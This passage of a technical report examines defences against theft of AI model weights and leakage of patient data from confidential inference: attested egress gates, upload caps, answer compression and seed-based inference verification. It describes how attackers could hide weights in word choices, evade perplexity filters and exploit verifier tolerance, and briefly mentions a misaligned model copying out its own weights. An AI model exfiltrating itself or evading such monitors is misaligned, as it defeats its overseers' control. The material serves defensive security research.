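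In a rented data centre, the provider's staff would install the link, so the customer would have to trust the provider with the hardware, though not with the software. Asad and colleagues make the same distinction. They trust the company that houses the machines not to attack the hardware, but distrust it as the operator of the hypervisor. A hospital that accepts this split could rely on a slow link that the provider installed while refusing to rely on the provider's firewall. The split is questionable after TEE.fail, since the equipment for a physical attack is now cheap, but anyone who rents confidential hardware already makes the same assumption about the processors.

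### Making the gate a condition

The company and the hospital can use attestation to refuse to work with a system that has no gate. With a separate gateway, this could work as follows.

1. The gate starts in its own CVM and generates a pair of keys there. Its attestation report includes a hash of the public key, so anyone who checks the report knows which key belongs to this gate.
2. The key-release authority checks the gate's report, including a measurement of its rules, together with the reports for the inference server's CVM and GPU.
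3. If all of them match the policy, the authority sends the model key to the inference server. If the gate is missing or has the wrong rules, the server never gets readable weights.
4. The hospital checks the gate's report in the same way before it sends a patient's record.
5. The inference server's CVM encrypts everything it sends out so that only the gate can decrypt it.
6. The gate decrypts each message, applies its rules, and encrypts the permitted ones for their recipients.

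If the host now routes packets around the gate, whoever receives them gets ciphertext. The system also fails closed without an extra mechanism, because nobody can read the server's output while the gate is down.

The weak point is the encryption in step 5. It protects against a meddling host and network configuration mistakes, but it can't force a compromised inference server to use the gate's key. The server could encrypt the records with a key the attacker holds, and a host helping the attacker would deliver them.

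So the encryption has to happen in a component that the inference server cannot bypass. This could be a small program in the CVM that controls the network connection, takes everything the server tries to send, and can encrypt only for the gate. It must also control the CVM's other exits. The content checks can go in the separate gateway, so the program can be short enough for people to verify. An attacker who breaks into the inference server would still have to break one of these two components.

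The gateway is a risk because it reads every output and has a connection to the outside. A crafted answer might exploit a bug in the gateway's content checker and take over the checker. The company can limit the damage by running the checker in a sandbox that can return only "pass" or "block", while a simpler program forwards approved messages unchanged. A compromised checker could then let bad messages through, but it could not send its own.

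Servers that passed attestation and received the model key still have it if someone later discovers a flaw in the gate. Short-lived certificates help with this problem. In Asad and colleagues' design, certificates last for hours, and a workload has to pass attestation again to renew one. If the company withdrew its approval of the flawed gate, the gate's certificate would soon expire and the small program in the CVM would stop sending to it.

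The other problem is that someone who had extracted an attestation key from a processor, as in TEE.fail, could forge a gate. The genuine inference server would then encrypt every answer for the attacker, so a forged gate would be about as damaging as a forged inference server.

### A proposal for controlled release

*Beyond Attestation* proposes a common way for different companies to build and check this kind of gate. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is addressed to the IETF's working group on remote attestation, but it is an individual submission by Das, whose listed affiliation is "Independent Inventor". The current version dates from September 2026 and expires on 10 March 2027. The IETF says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress.

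The draft's intended status is "Informational", so it isn't meant to become a standard, and it defines no protocol or message format. Building the design may require a licence. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026) is a patent disclosure dated 31 August, and the draft mentions published international patent applications on the architecture. The draft also lists about 20 related drafts by the same author, which apply the idea to subjects such as payments, satellite radio and children's access to adult content.

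The central rule is that computing something does not authorise anyone to release it. Das applies this rule to "Sensitive Model Information", meaning anything about the model that deserves stricter treatment than ordinary answers, such as weights, internal activations and detailed token probabilities. Each item starts as a "Candidate Release" that nobody outside can use. A protected component checks the type of information, the destination and the amount already released. If these are acceptable, it deducts the item from an allowance and issues an authorisation valid only for that release or a narrow class of releases. The "Finality Sink", the first controlled boundary at which outsiders could use the information, checks the authorisation before letting the item out.

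In the draft's main example, a partner of a model developer may receive up to 100 responses with detailed token probabilities, which reveal more about a model than its text does. The partner has received 99 and asks for another. The response passes the checks, the count moves to 100, and the response leaves. If the partner asks again, the model may still compute a response, but it stays inside because the limit has been reached. An attacker then restores an old copy of the virtual machine in which the count was 20. This does not change the real count, which is stored where restoring the machine cannot affect it. Presenting the authorisation for the hundredth response again also fails, because it has already been used.

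The Finality Sink is a role that a gateway, a program in a TEE, the GPU's firmware or a network device can fill. The concept adds little to Anderson's reference monitor, but the details around it are more useful. A count that survives restarts matters greatly when the host is the adversary, and older descriptions of reference monitors had less reason to discuss it. Das also insists that the check happen at the exit, so that an earlier approval cannot cover a different message or recipient. Two other drafts would create signed records of completed inferences or of actions by software. Das points out that such records cannot prevent a leak, although a missing one can expose it afterwards.

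The draft also proposes that attestation results include claims about the gate, such as which rules are active, whether the count resists rollback and whether other exits are under control. This would give the hospital a standard way to ask about the gate. Das warns that a "yes" to the question about other exits is worth little without evidence about the firmware, device settings and debugging configuration that control them. A software-only gateway can apply the same rules, but it cannot provide assurance about paths it does not control.

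For the hospital, the draft's biggest gap is that it exempts ordinary output, which includes a search query that contains a patient's diagnosis and an answer whose wording encodes part of the weights. Das recognises that a compromised server could label restricted information as ordinary and send it through the unrestricted path, so he proposes determining each item's type inside the protected component. That is the right place to do it, but the draft offers no method for the hard part, which is recognising weights disguised as text.

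There is also no evidence of how much overhead the design would add. The accompanying software is a small Python program with a database, and Das says nobody should use it to infer how the design would perform in a production service. The draft does not specify how quickly a gate should stop accepting an authorisation after someone revokes it during a long session.

### How existing designs compare

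Amazon's Nitro Enclaves come close to having a single exit by design. An enclave has no network connection or permanent storage of its own, only a local channel to the virtual machine that started it. That machine is a natural place for a gate, but it is outside the enclave, so whoever administers the machine controls the gate.

C8s, a design for running confidential workloads on Kubernetes, is closer to the separate attested gateway. It comes from Confidential.ai, the company behind the GPU benchmarks described earlier, and this description relies on the company's own paper. One of its five principles, "Secure the egress", requires every component to encrypt its outgoing traffic and send it only to verified destinations. Each workload gets a certificate after it passes attestation, and a proxy intercepts and encrypts the workload's TCP connections. A machine without a certificate cannot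 take part in these connections, even if the cluster's administrator directs traffic to it.

Answers leave through a router with its own CVM and attestation. In the default configuration, the router decrypts each answer and encrypts it again for the user, so it is the right place for a gate. However, Asad and colleagues use it only to route traffic, and they describe no content checks, volume limits or list of permitted internet destinations. They also don't explain how a tool call would reach a search company, which would have no certificate. The principle keeps data from going to an unverified machine in the cluster, but a compromised inference server could still put one patient's record into an answer sent to another patient's doctor.

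The release of model keys does not depend on the router either. C8s releases a key if three conditions hold.

- The CVM's measurement is on the approved list and its firmware is recent enough.
- The workload's software image is on the approved list.
- The policy for that key allows this combination of CVM and software to have it.

The company could add the gate as a fourth condition without new hardware. In the recommended configuration, the owner of a secret runs a service that independently checks each workload's attestation and then encrypts the secret for that workload. The company could program this service to also require the router's attestation report before releasing the model key.

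C8s has an optional router that forwards answers without being able to read them, because the inference server encrypts each answer with the user's own key. A hospital that distrusts the router would prefer this. But the router can then check only an answer's size, timing and destination, so the hospital has to choose between hiding answers from a gate like this and letting the gate inspect them.

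Asad and colleagues acknowledge that their controls check which software starts but not how it behaves afterwards, and that an attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved image inside the TEE. They also treat copying a model through repeated queries as out of scope.

NVIDIA's reference architecture for Confidential Containers, which runs Kubernetes workloads in CVMs, relies more on the host. The host's operator enforces the cluster's network rules, and NVIDIA also trusts the operator to keep sensitive content out of the platform's logs. NVIDIA says that the key-release policy brings together everything the parties have agreed, including the permitted network paths. That is the right aim, but Kubernetes normally enforces its network rules outside the confidential workload. An operator could therefore remove a rule without changing the workload's measurements, and the authority would still release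 the key.

The hospital could ask the company to put a filter in the measured image as well. A record could then reach a forbidden destination only if an intruder defeated the filter and the provider failed to enforce its network rules.

### Outbound flows in NIST's draft guidance

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the whole computing environment of an AI data centre. It is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-239, and was open for comment until 25 September 2026. It is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein expects, in its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), that the final version could become part of government procurement and other contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

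The draft places two gates between the data centre and the outside world. An AI gateway receives users' requests and passes them to the models. It can limit request rates, count tokens and filter sensitive information, and Guo and Tomlinson call it a "critical security chokepoint". A separate data transfer node moves large data sets in and out, and they consider monitoring and logging essential there. They address limits on outbound volume most directly in one sentence, where they write that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of their ingress and egress gateways. They don't suggest a rate or explain how to choose one.

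These recommendations support having a gate but give little guidance on who should run it. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data-centre operators, similar to the one in the hospital case. They also recommend confidential computing to keep data from the operator, but their paragraph on it does not cover what the workload may send out.

The omission matters because Guo and Tomlinson also want operators to log users' queries and the models' responses to detect attempts to copy a model. In the hospital case, the cloud provider could keep such logs only if the company ended its TLS connections at the provider's gateway, which would expose every patient's record. An attested gateway inside the boundary could inspect the text without showing it to the provider, but someone would still have to decide what it may log and who may read the logs.

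## Limiting how much data can leave

A gate needs access to the unencrypted answer to inspect it. A volume cap only counts bytes, so a firewall or a slow physical link can enforce one even on encrypted traffic.

A cap on outgoing data can help protect a large model's weights because they are far larger than its answers. The weights take up about a terabyte and a text answer takes up a few kilobytes, so a limit can be high enough for every answer users need and still make copying the weights very slow. Most secrets are too small to protect this way. A company's source code or its executives' email would fit under any limit loose enough for the business to operate.

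### How long a theft would take

If all the weights have to pass through the cap, the time needed to remove them is

*T = S ÷ (R × f)*,

where *S* is the size of the weights, *R* is the permitted rate, and *f* is the share of the permitted traffic that the attacker can use.

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, and the provider sends out 1 terabyte of answers a day and caps daily output at that amount.

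| Situation | Permitted rate | Attacker's share | Time to remove the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 TB a day | 100% | 1 day |
| Ten sites with separate caps, one of them compromised | 100 GB a day | 100% | 10 days |
| The same, with the theft hidden among real answers | 100 GB a day | 1% | 1,000 days |

A thousand days is nearly three years, by which time the stolen model would probably be out of date. The figures depend on several assumptions:

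- The attacker controls only one of the ten sites. An attacker who controlled all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each, which would cut the time back to 1 day, or 100 days at a 1% share.
- The attacker needs the full terabyte. Someone willing to accept a less accurate copy could store each parameter in fewer bits and finish sooner.
- The cap covers every exit, including disks that somebody could carry out of the building.
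- The attacker cannot reset the count, for example by restarting the gate.
- The service sends mainly text. A million images of 1 megabyte each would add another terabyte, and the cap would have to allow for them.

The thousand hospitals in the earlier example would need a cap of only 40 gigabytes a day. If an attacker could use only 1% of that cap, the theft would take nearly seven years instead of 25 days.

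Padding can undo some of this protection. Suppose the inference server sends dummy packets to hide its traffic patterns, and they triple its traffic to 120 gigabytes a day. The cap would have to triple too, and an attacker could use the dummy packets to send out all the weights in under two weeks without altering any real answers. The company can avoid this by adding the padding in a separate gateway, after the server's traffic has passed the cap.

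### The 2024 proposal for upload limits

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is an early detailed version of the idea. It argues that if a model's total output over its working life takes up less space than its weights, a lifetime limit could make it impossible to steal the weights over the network, whereas a daily limit only slows the theft.

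Redwood argues that this might be achievable for a developer's best model. A developer that expected to use far more compute for inference than for training would have done better to put more into training a stronger model. Redwood therefore expects the model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, possibly far fewer. Under the Chinchilla rule, a research finding about how to divide a training budget, a model has about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. Redwood concludes that the number of generated tokens might be roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

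That conclusion is generous. If the model processed 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, it would process 2,000 tokens per parameter. Many of those would be prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre, but the gap is still large. Redwood acknowledges that this ratio is the main uncertainty, and that the argument is weaker for cheaper models built for heavy use.

As an extreme test, Redwood imagines a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for every person on earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. As plain text, those tokens would take up about 32 times as much space as the weights. Compressed to 1 bit per token, they would take up the same space as the weights, and at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of it. The proposal therefore depends on compressing the output.

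1. An outer data centre receives the doctor's question and passes it to an inner data centre, which holds the weights. If the model will choose words at random, the outer data centre also supplies the random seed that determines those choices.
2. The strong model in the inner data centre writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model that the company can afford to lose. Words that the weaker model predicts confidently take up almost no space.
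4. The outer data centre has a copy of the weaker model, so it can reconstruct the exact answer and send it to the doctor.

The cap applies to traffic from the inner data centre to the outer one. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger compressed a language model's answers to less than 1 bit per token. Redwood thought that reaching 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write answers that a weaker model can predict.

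Redwood also suggests keeping rejected drafts and the model's intermediate reasoning inside. Another suggestion is to regularly shuffle the order of the model's neurons, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes it harder to combine pieces stolen at different times. To count the traffic reliably, the data centre could split the signal in its optical cables and feed it to several independent monitors.

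The post gives a 25% chance that upload limits can fairly cheaply force attackers to get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they are at least a useful line of defence. These are guesses by an author who claims no security expertise and had not asked experts to review the post.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a more modest version of the idea. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on 22 May 2025. These were among more than 100 security controls protecting its model weights.

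Anthropic's controls combine limits with detection. An attacker who moves a lot of data creates unusual traffic, which Anthropic's security systems can block. The company hoped eventually to set limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before being caught. It also reported that the work had forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which is useful at any limit.

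In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says the controls make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes a stronger claim, citing Anthropic as an example of using egress limits for "strong guarantees". Anthropic's security programme is meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. Its scope does not include state-sponsored teams with novel attacks, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

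Neither statement gives the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic issued another risk report in August 2026, so the February wording may be out of date. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the newer report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A model that tried to copy its own weights out would face the same cap as a human thief.

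### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter arrangement. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from AI laboratories. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It means protection that could plausibly stop operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

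The draft puts the weights, and every system that needs direct access to them, in a "Weight Enclave". This is a separate network inside a single building, not a TEE, and it runs only approved, signed code. The enclave sits inside a larger network for the laboratory's research, which has no connection to the outside world.

In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the Weight Enclave. This cap is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. Data too large to send under the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which would have to exchange large amounts of data. The draft lists this problem as an open question.

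To stay under the cap, the laboratory processes outputs before they leave the Weight Enclave. It can remove the model's reasoning, combine results, or extract only the information needed. A highly capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for less capable models in the outer network to carry out.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and say a laboratory needs other controls where this is not true. They don't specify a rate, so each organisation would set its own based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

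The design does not work for the hospital because it prohibits external connections. It is mainly for laboratories that use their best models to automate their own research, where the people who read the outputs work on the same sealed network. A company with paying customers could still follow the same order of steps, processing the outputs next to the weights and applying the cap immediately afterwards.

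### Busy services and uneven traffic

A large provider's daily text output may be as large as a model's weights. An update to Redwood's post cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At four bytes per token, that is about half a terabyte. A single company-wide cap at that volume would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by only a couple of days, and probably less now that usage has grown.

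However, no single site has to carry all this traffic. Separate caps for each site, or even each server, limit what an attacker can take from any one of them. If a thousand servers each send 1 gigabyte a day, stealing a terabyte through one server would take 1,000 days. But a provider's servers usually run the same software, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one may let them into all. Separate caps help most when the sites also have separate administrators and passwords, and when somebody watches the total traffic.

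Traffic also comes in bursts. If the company set the cap at its average rate, doctors would lose answers on a busy morning. If it set the cap at four times the average, an attacker could usually use three quarters of the permitted traffic without disturbing anyone.

A common solution is a token bucket, in which "tokens" are units of allowance, unrelated to language-model tokens. The allowance builds up at a steady rate to a fixed maximum, and sending data uses it up. If the allowance grows by 100 gigabytes a day and the maximum is 20 gigabytes, the service can send 20 gigabytes in a burst but never more than 120 gigabytes in any 24 hours.

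This handles the bursts but leaves spare capacity. If the service normally sends 60 of its 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker could use the other 40 and remove a terabyte in 25 days. The 1% share in the earlier example therefore requires comparing the traffic with what the service should have sent, for instance by checking it against customers' bills. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends matching each outgoing message to an incoming request. An intruder would then need an accomplice or a customer account to receive the stolen data.

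Another problem with the one-day figure is that an attacker probably couldn't use 100% of the traffic for long, because customers would notice that they were receiving pieces of a stolen model instead of answers. But somebody would still have to recognise the outage as a theft and disconnect the servers. Without a cap, a 100-gigabit-per-second network link could carry out a terabyte in 80 seconds, before anyone had read the first alert. A cap that stretches this to ten days gives the security team time to act.

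A careful attacker would hide the weights in real answers by letting the stolen data determine the choice between equally good words. Redwood expects this to be hard at a high rate because users would notice strange text. A 1% share requires only about a third of a bit per token, or one choice between two words every three tokens, so 1% isn't obviously a safe upper limit. Replaying outputs on a trusted machine could reduce the share further.

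### Compressing the answers

The company can set a lower cap if it makes legitimate answers smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much smaller the answers could get. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

| Method | What the user receives | Compressed size as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gzip, a standard compression program | The exact answer | 77% |
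| Prediction by a 7-billion-parameter model | The exact answer | 18% |
| The same model, adapted to the topic | The exact answer | 9 to 10% |
| Asking the strong model for a short rewrite, then compressing it | A shorter answer | 3.4 to 3.9% |
| Ten yes-or-no answers from the strong model | An answer written by a weaker model | 0.06 to 0.37% |

The first three results are for real conversations with chatbots, the fourth is for competition mathematics, and the last is for benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Rinberg and colleagues measured the original size as a list of token numbers, which takes up about half as much space as plain text. An answer compressed to 10% of that size needs about 1.5 bits per token, or roughly a twentieth of its size as plain text. The provider that sends a terabyte of plain text a day could lower its daily cap to about 50 gigabytes, and an attacker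 who used the whole allowance would need 20 days instead of one to take out a terabyte.

The last method is the most striking but the least convincing. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only Opus's ten answers need to be sent out under the data cap, at one bit each. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, this method corrected 23 to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on the harder ones.

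But Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, it corrected 6.5% of these problems alone and 7.9% with Opus. On competition mathematics, it did better alone. Opus also had the correct solution, which it would not have in a real service. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from making Haiku check its work, and the ten bits from Opus added little.

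A hospital would probably insist on one of the exact methods, so that doctors receive the words the strong model wrote. But these methods require the machines at both ends to calculate identical probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message impossible to decode.

Attackers can use compression too. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how far an attacker could shrink them, and considers making weights less compressible as a defence. If an attacker could use a copy a quarter of the original size, cutting the cap to a twentieth would make the theft take only five times as long, rather than twenty.

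Compression also does little about data hidden in the wording. In the one-terabyte example, a 1% share gives the attacker 10 gigabytes a day. If the attacker hides the data in word choices that look like ordinary randomness, the compressed answers must still include those choices. The attacker's 10 gigabytes would then make up 20% of a 50-gigabyte allowance, and the theft would take 100 days with or without compression. Redwood's shared random seed should help, because any choice that differed from what the seed would produce would take up extra space.

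### What a cap cannot protect

A volume cap protects the company's weights much better than it protects the hospital's patients. Even a strict limit of 1 gigabyte a day would let out 50,000 prompts of 20 kilobytes each, or the names and diagnoses of 20 million people. Passwords and other short secrets would also fit, including the key that decrypts the weights, so the company also has to restrict who can keep copies of the encrypted model files.

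Research ideas are also small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI companies could protect the techniques behind their models, found that these ideas are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A thief who learned how to train a better model might not need to steal the weights.

Caps also don't stop harmful content in an ordinary answer. Instructions for making a weapon could fit into a few kilobytes, and a tool call that deletes a hospital's appointments could be shorter than an ordinary reply. Redwood also points out that an intruder could leave the weights where they are, run the model on the company's own GPUs, and send out only the answers.

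## Checking that the outputs are the ones the model should have produced

An attacker who has taken over the inference server can get the most stolen data out under a volume cap by hiding it in answers that doctors expect to receive. A gate that can read the answers could check for hidden data by having a trusted machine run the model again and seeing whether it chooses the same words. This works better than just reading the text, which is a poor way to find hidden data.

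### What content filters miss

The simplest content filters search for patterns. The hospital could block any search query that contains a patient number or a name from its patient list, and the company could block anything in the format of its encryption keys. These filters are useful for catching accidents, such as an error message that quotes a prompt. But they only recognise data in a form that somebody anticipated. A patient number spelled out in words gets past a search for ten digits, and encrypted data has no recognisable pattern.

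A perplexity filter is broader. It uses a language model to measure how surprising each token is, given the text before it, and flags text that is too surprising on average. This stops the crudest thefts. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, a server could hide 16 bits of stolen data in each token, but the output would be gibberish and the filter would flag it.

A perplexity filter misses data hidden in choices between equally good words, because the model normally makes those choices at random and none of them looks wrong. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) cites a 2002 theorem that applies to any efficient filter that examines only the messages. Assuming standard cryptography works, for any such filter there is a way to hide data so that the filter flags the messages containing it barely more often than honest messages. The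 method the theorem constructs is too slow to use, so the theorem describes a limit on filters and not a practical attack.

Attackers can also evade a check on average surprise by matching the average it expects. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, ran models at reduced precision and adjusted the randomness of their word choices until the average surprise matched that of the original model. Detectors that relied on this average then did little better than chance. The experiment concerned providers who secretly serve a cheaper model, but a filter against theft has the same weakness, because a huge number of different answers share the same average.

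### Replaying an answer

Inference verification removes most of an attacker's freedom to choose what the server outputs. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a trusted component commits to a seed before the inference server starts generating an answer, the seed fixes the random choices, so in principle only one answer is correct.

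1. The trusted component picks a seed for the doctor's question and logs it with the prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. The inference server writes the answer using that seed. A trusted logger records the answer as it leaves.
3. A verification server selects logged answers at random, in a way that the inference server cannot predict.
4. It passes the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model, which gives the model's scores for every possible next token at each position.
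5. It applies the seed to those scores, works out which token the inference server should have sent at each position, and compares it with the token that left.

The verification server checks each token of the original answer against the text that came before it. If the server wrote a new answer instead, a single different word would make the rest of the two texts diverge. Checking is also faster than writing a new answer, because the GPU can process all the positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

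Other methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. These are good at detecting a substituted model, but they don't catch hidden data, because a dishonest server could write any text, run the real model over it, and submit the matching calculations. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted server, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need 23 days of preparation and then 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

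### The Gumbel-Max rule

To replay a random choice, the verification server has to know exactly how the inference server uses the seed. Many inference programs, including the popular vLLM, use the Gumbel-Max rule:

*t* = argmax over *i* of (*ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*).

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's raw score, or logit, for token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much randomness affects the choice. The seed determines *gᵢ*, a random number drawn for each token from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. The program adds *ℓᵢ*/*T* and *gᵢ* for each token and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, each token is picked exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, so committing to a seed doesn't make the answers worse.

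Suppose the model has written "Take the tablets with", three tokens could follow, and the temperature is 1. The table shows how the next token is chosen for two seeds.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise, seed A | Total, seed A | Noise, seed B | Total, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 2.00 | 56% | 0.09 | 2.09 | 0.09 | 2.09 |
| water | 1.50 | 34% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| milk | 0.20 | 9% | −0.19 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.01 |

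Both seeds prescribe "water". If the server sends "food" under seed A, a perplexity filter would not flag it, because "food" is the most likely word. The verification server can calculate that "food" fell 0.91 short of "water". Karvonen and colleagues use this gap as the token's score. The score is zero when the server sends the prescribed token, and would be 2.99 if the server sent "milk".

Under seed B, "food" lost by only 0.01, and an honest server could easily have sent it.

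### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A GPU adds up long lists of numbers for every token, in an order that depends on its design, its software, and how many other requests it is handling.

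Suppose rounding makes the verification server calculate the logit of "food" as 2.02 instead of 2.00. Under seed A, "water" still scores well above "food". Under seed B, "food" now scores 2.11 and "water" 2.10, so the verification server selects "food" and counts the honest server's "water" as a mismatch.

These near-ties are uncommon. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest typically had only two or three plausible alternatives. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and about 95% of the positions in the texts had only one continuation. When they ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on their own machine, the figure rose to 99.8%, presumably because they controlled the load and the hardware.

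Special software can make both machines produce identical outputs if they use the same hardware, so the verifier only has to check that the outputs are equal. Large providers usually run several types of GPU and several versions of their software, so their verifiers have to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can hide altered outputs among them.

### A game between a thief and a warden

Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The attacker controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside. The server receives a seed and a random string of bits that stands for the weights. It writes a response, and a warden checks the response against the seed. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses. Otherwise the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from the response, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right. A good warden rarely flags honest responses and keeps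 the attacker's chance of winning hardly better than guessing.

If the warden in the game would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ *k* bits there. In the example, a warden that tolerated gaps of up to 0.05 would accept only "water" under seed A, so the server could send nothing. Under seed B it would accept "water" or "food", which allows one bit. If 2% of positions were like seed B and the rest like seed A, the limit would be 0.02 bits per token. This limit holds for any strategy the attacker uses, even if the accomplice knows the seed.

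It does depend on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly and doesn't leak anything itself.
- The log contains every message that left, exactly as it left.
- The attacker cannot predict or influence which answers the verification server will check.
- The attacker cannot influence the seed.
- Data has no other way out, including through timing, and every answer corresponds to a request.

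An egress gate could meet the logging requirement, since every message passes through it. The verification server could run in its own TEE, so the hospital could check the server's software through attestation. Timing is harder to check, because a compromised server could send the correct tokens but leak information through when it sends them.

The paper's main threat model lets outside users choose their own seeds, but an appendix says they must not be able to. Following the appendix is safer, because an attacker who can influence the seed could send data out in answers that pass every check.

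### How much of the channel remains

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a smaller Qwen model. They gave each one 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and let it write up to 500 tokens per answer. They then counted the tokens the warden would have accepted at each position and used those counts to calculate the most any attacker could have sent, without building an attack.

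The warden sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if it is reasonably likely given the seed. Any other token is suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices by raw logit, and dangerous otherwise. The logit ranking was necessary because about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens on the larger Qwen model received the worst possible likelihood score.

Rinberg and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of the channel stayed usable on that model, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. In their example of a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

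The comparison overstates how much verification slows a theft. The 0.5% is relative to the theoretical maximum of about 16 bits per token, so it equals 0.08 bits, but nobody could use all 16 bits without sending gibberish. Fluent text can carry hidden data only to the extent that it is unpredictable, and the research on compressing answers suggests a limit of roughly 1.5 bits per token. Relative to that limit, the slowdown is closer to 20 times. If the service sends a terabyte of plain text a day, a theft hidden in fluent answers would take about three weeks without verification and about 400 days with it. The service may be as safe with verification as claimed, but it was less exposed beforehand than the example suggests.

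*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that the slowdown can fall from 200-fold to about 100-fold against a determined attacker.

### Two false-positive rates

The abstract of the paper by Rinberg and colleagues gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻², or 1%, but their list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. Their graphs plot the rate in percent, so they probably meant 0.01%.

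The difference matters a lot because the rate is per token. If the hospital receives 10,000 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each and the warden checks them all, a 0.01% rate would flag about 1,000 honest tokens a day. If the errors were independent, they would affect about one answer in ten. A 1% rate would flag 100,000 tokens, and almost every answer would contain one. The rate also counts only tokens that the warden classifies as dangerous. In the headline results, up to another 0.5% of tokens can be classified as suspicious, or five in a 1,000-token answer.

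No security team could investigate each of these, even at the lower rate. Rinberg and colleagues expect a provider to combine the scores across a user, a machine or a period of time before acting, but leave the method to the provider.

### An alarm that can run indefinitely

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show what can go wrong without such a method. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the two earlier papers. The team applied the three-class rule to streams of 250 responses from four models and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. This hard alarm went off on 98 to 100% of the honest streams, but on none of the attack streams when the attacker didn't know the seed.

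Nobody had recommended using the earlier rule this way. Even a low error rate can produce the false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built each stream by drawing at random from the same 250 answers, with repeats allowed. If only four of those answers contained a dangerous token, about 98% of the streams would include at least one of them. The 98% result came from the smaller Llama model, whose answers contained about 52,000 tokens in total. Four dangerous tokens would be a rate of 0.008%, which is another reason to think that 0.01% is the right reading of the earlier paper.

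The replacement method accumulates evidence over many answers, starting with where honest mismatches occur. Between 41 and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so a single mismatch means very little. But where the leading candidate tokens were closest, roughly 10 to 40% of honest tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the winning token was far ahead. A mismatch at a wide margin is therefore much stronger evidence than one at a near tie.

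The test works like a gambler who bets that the server is cheating.

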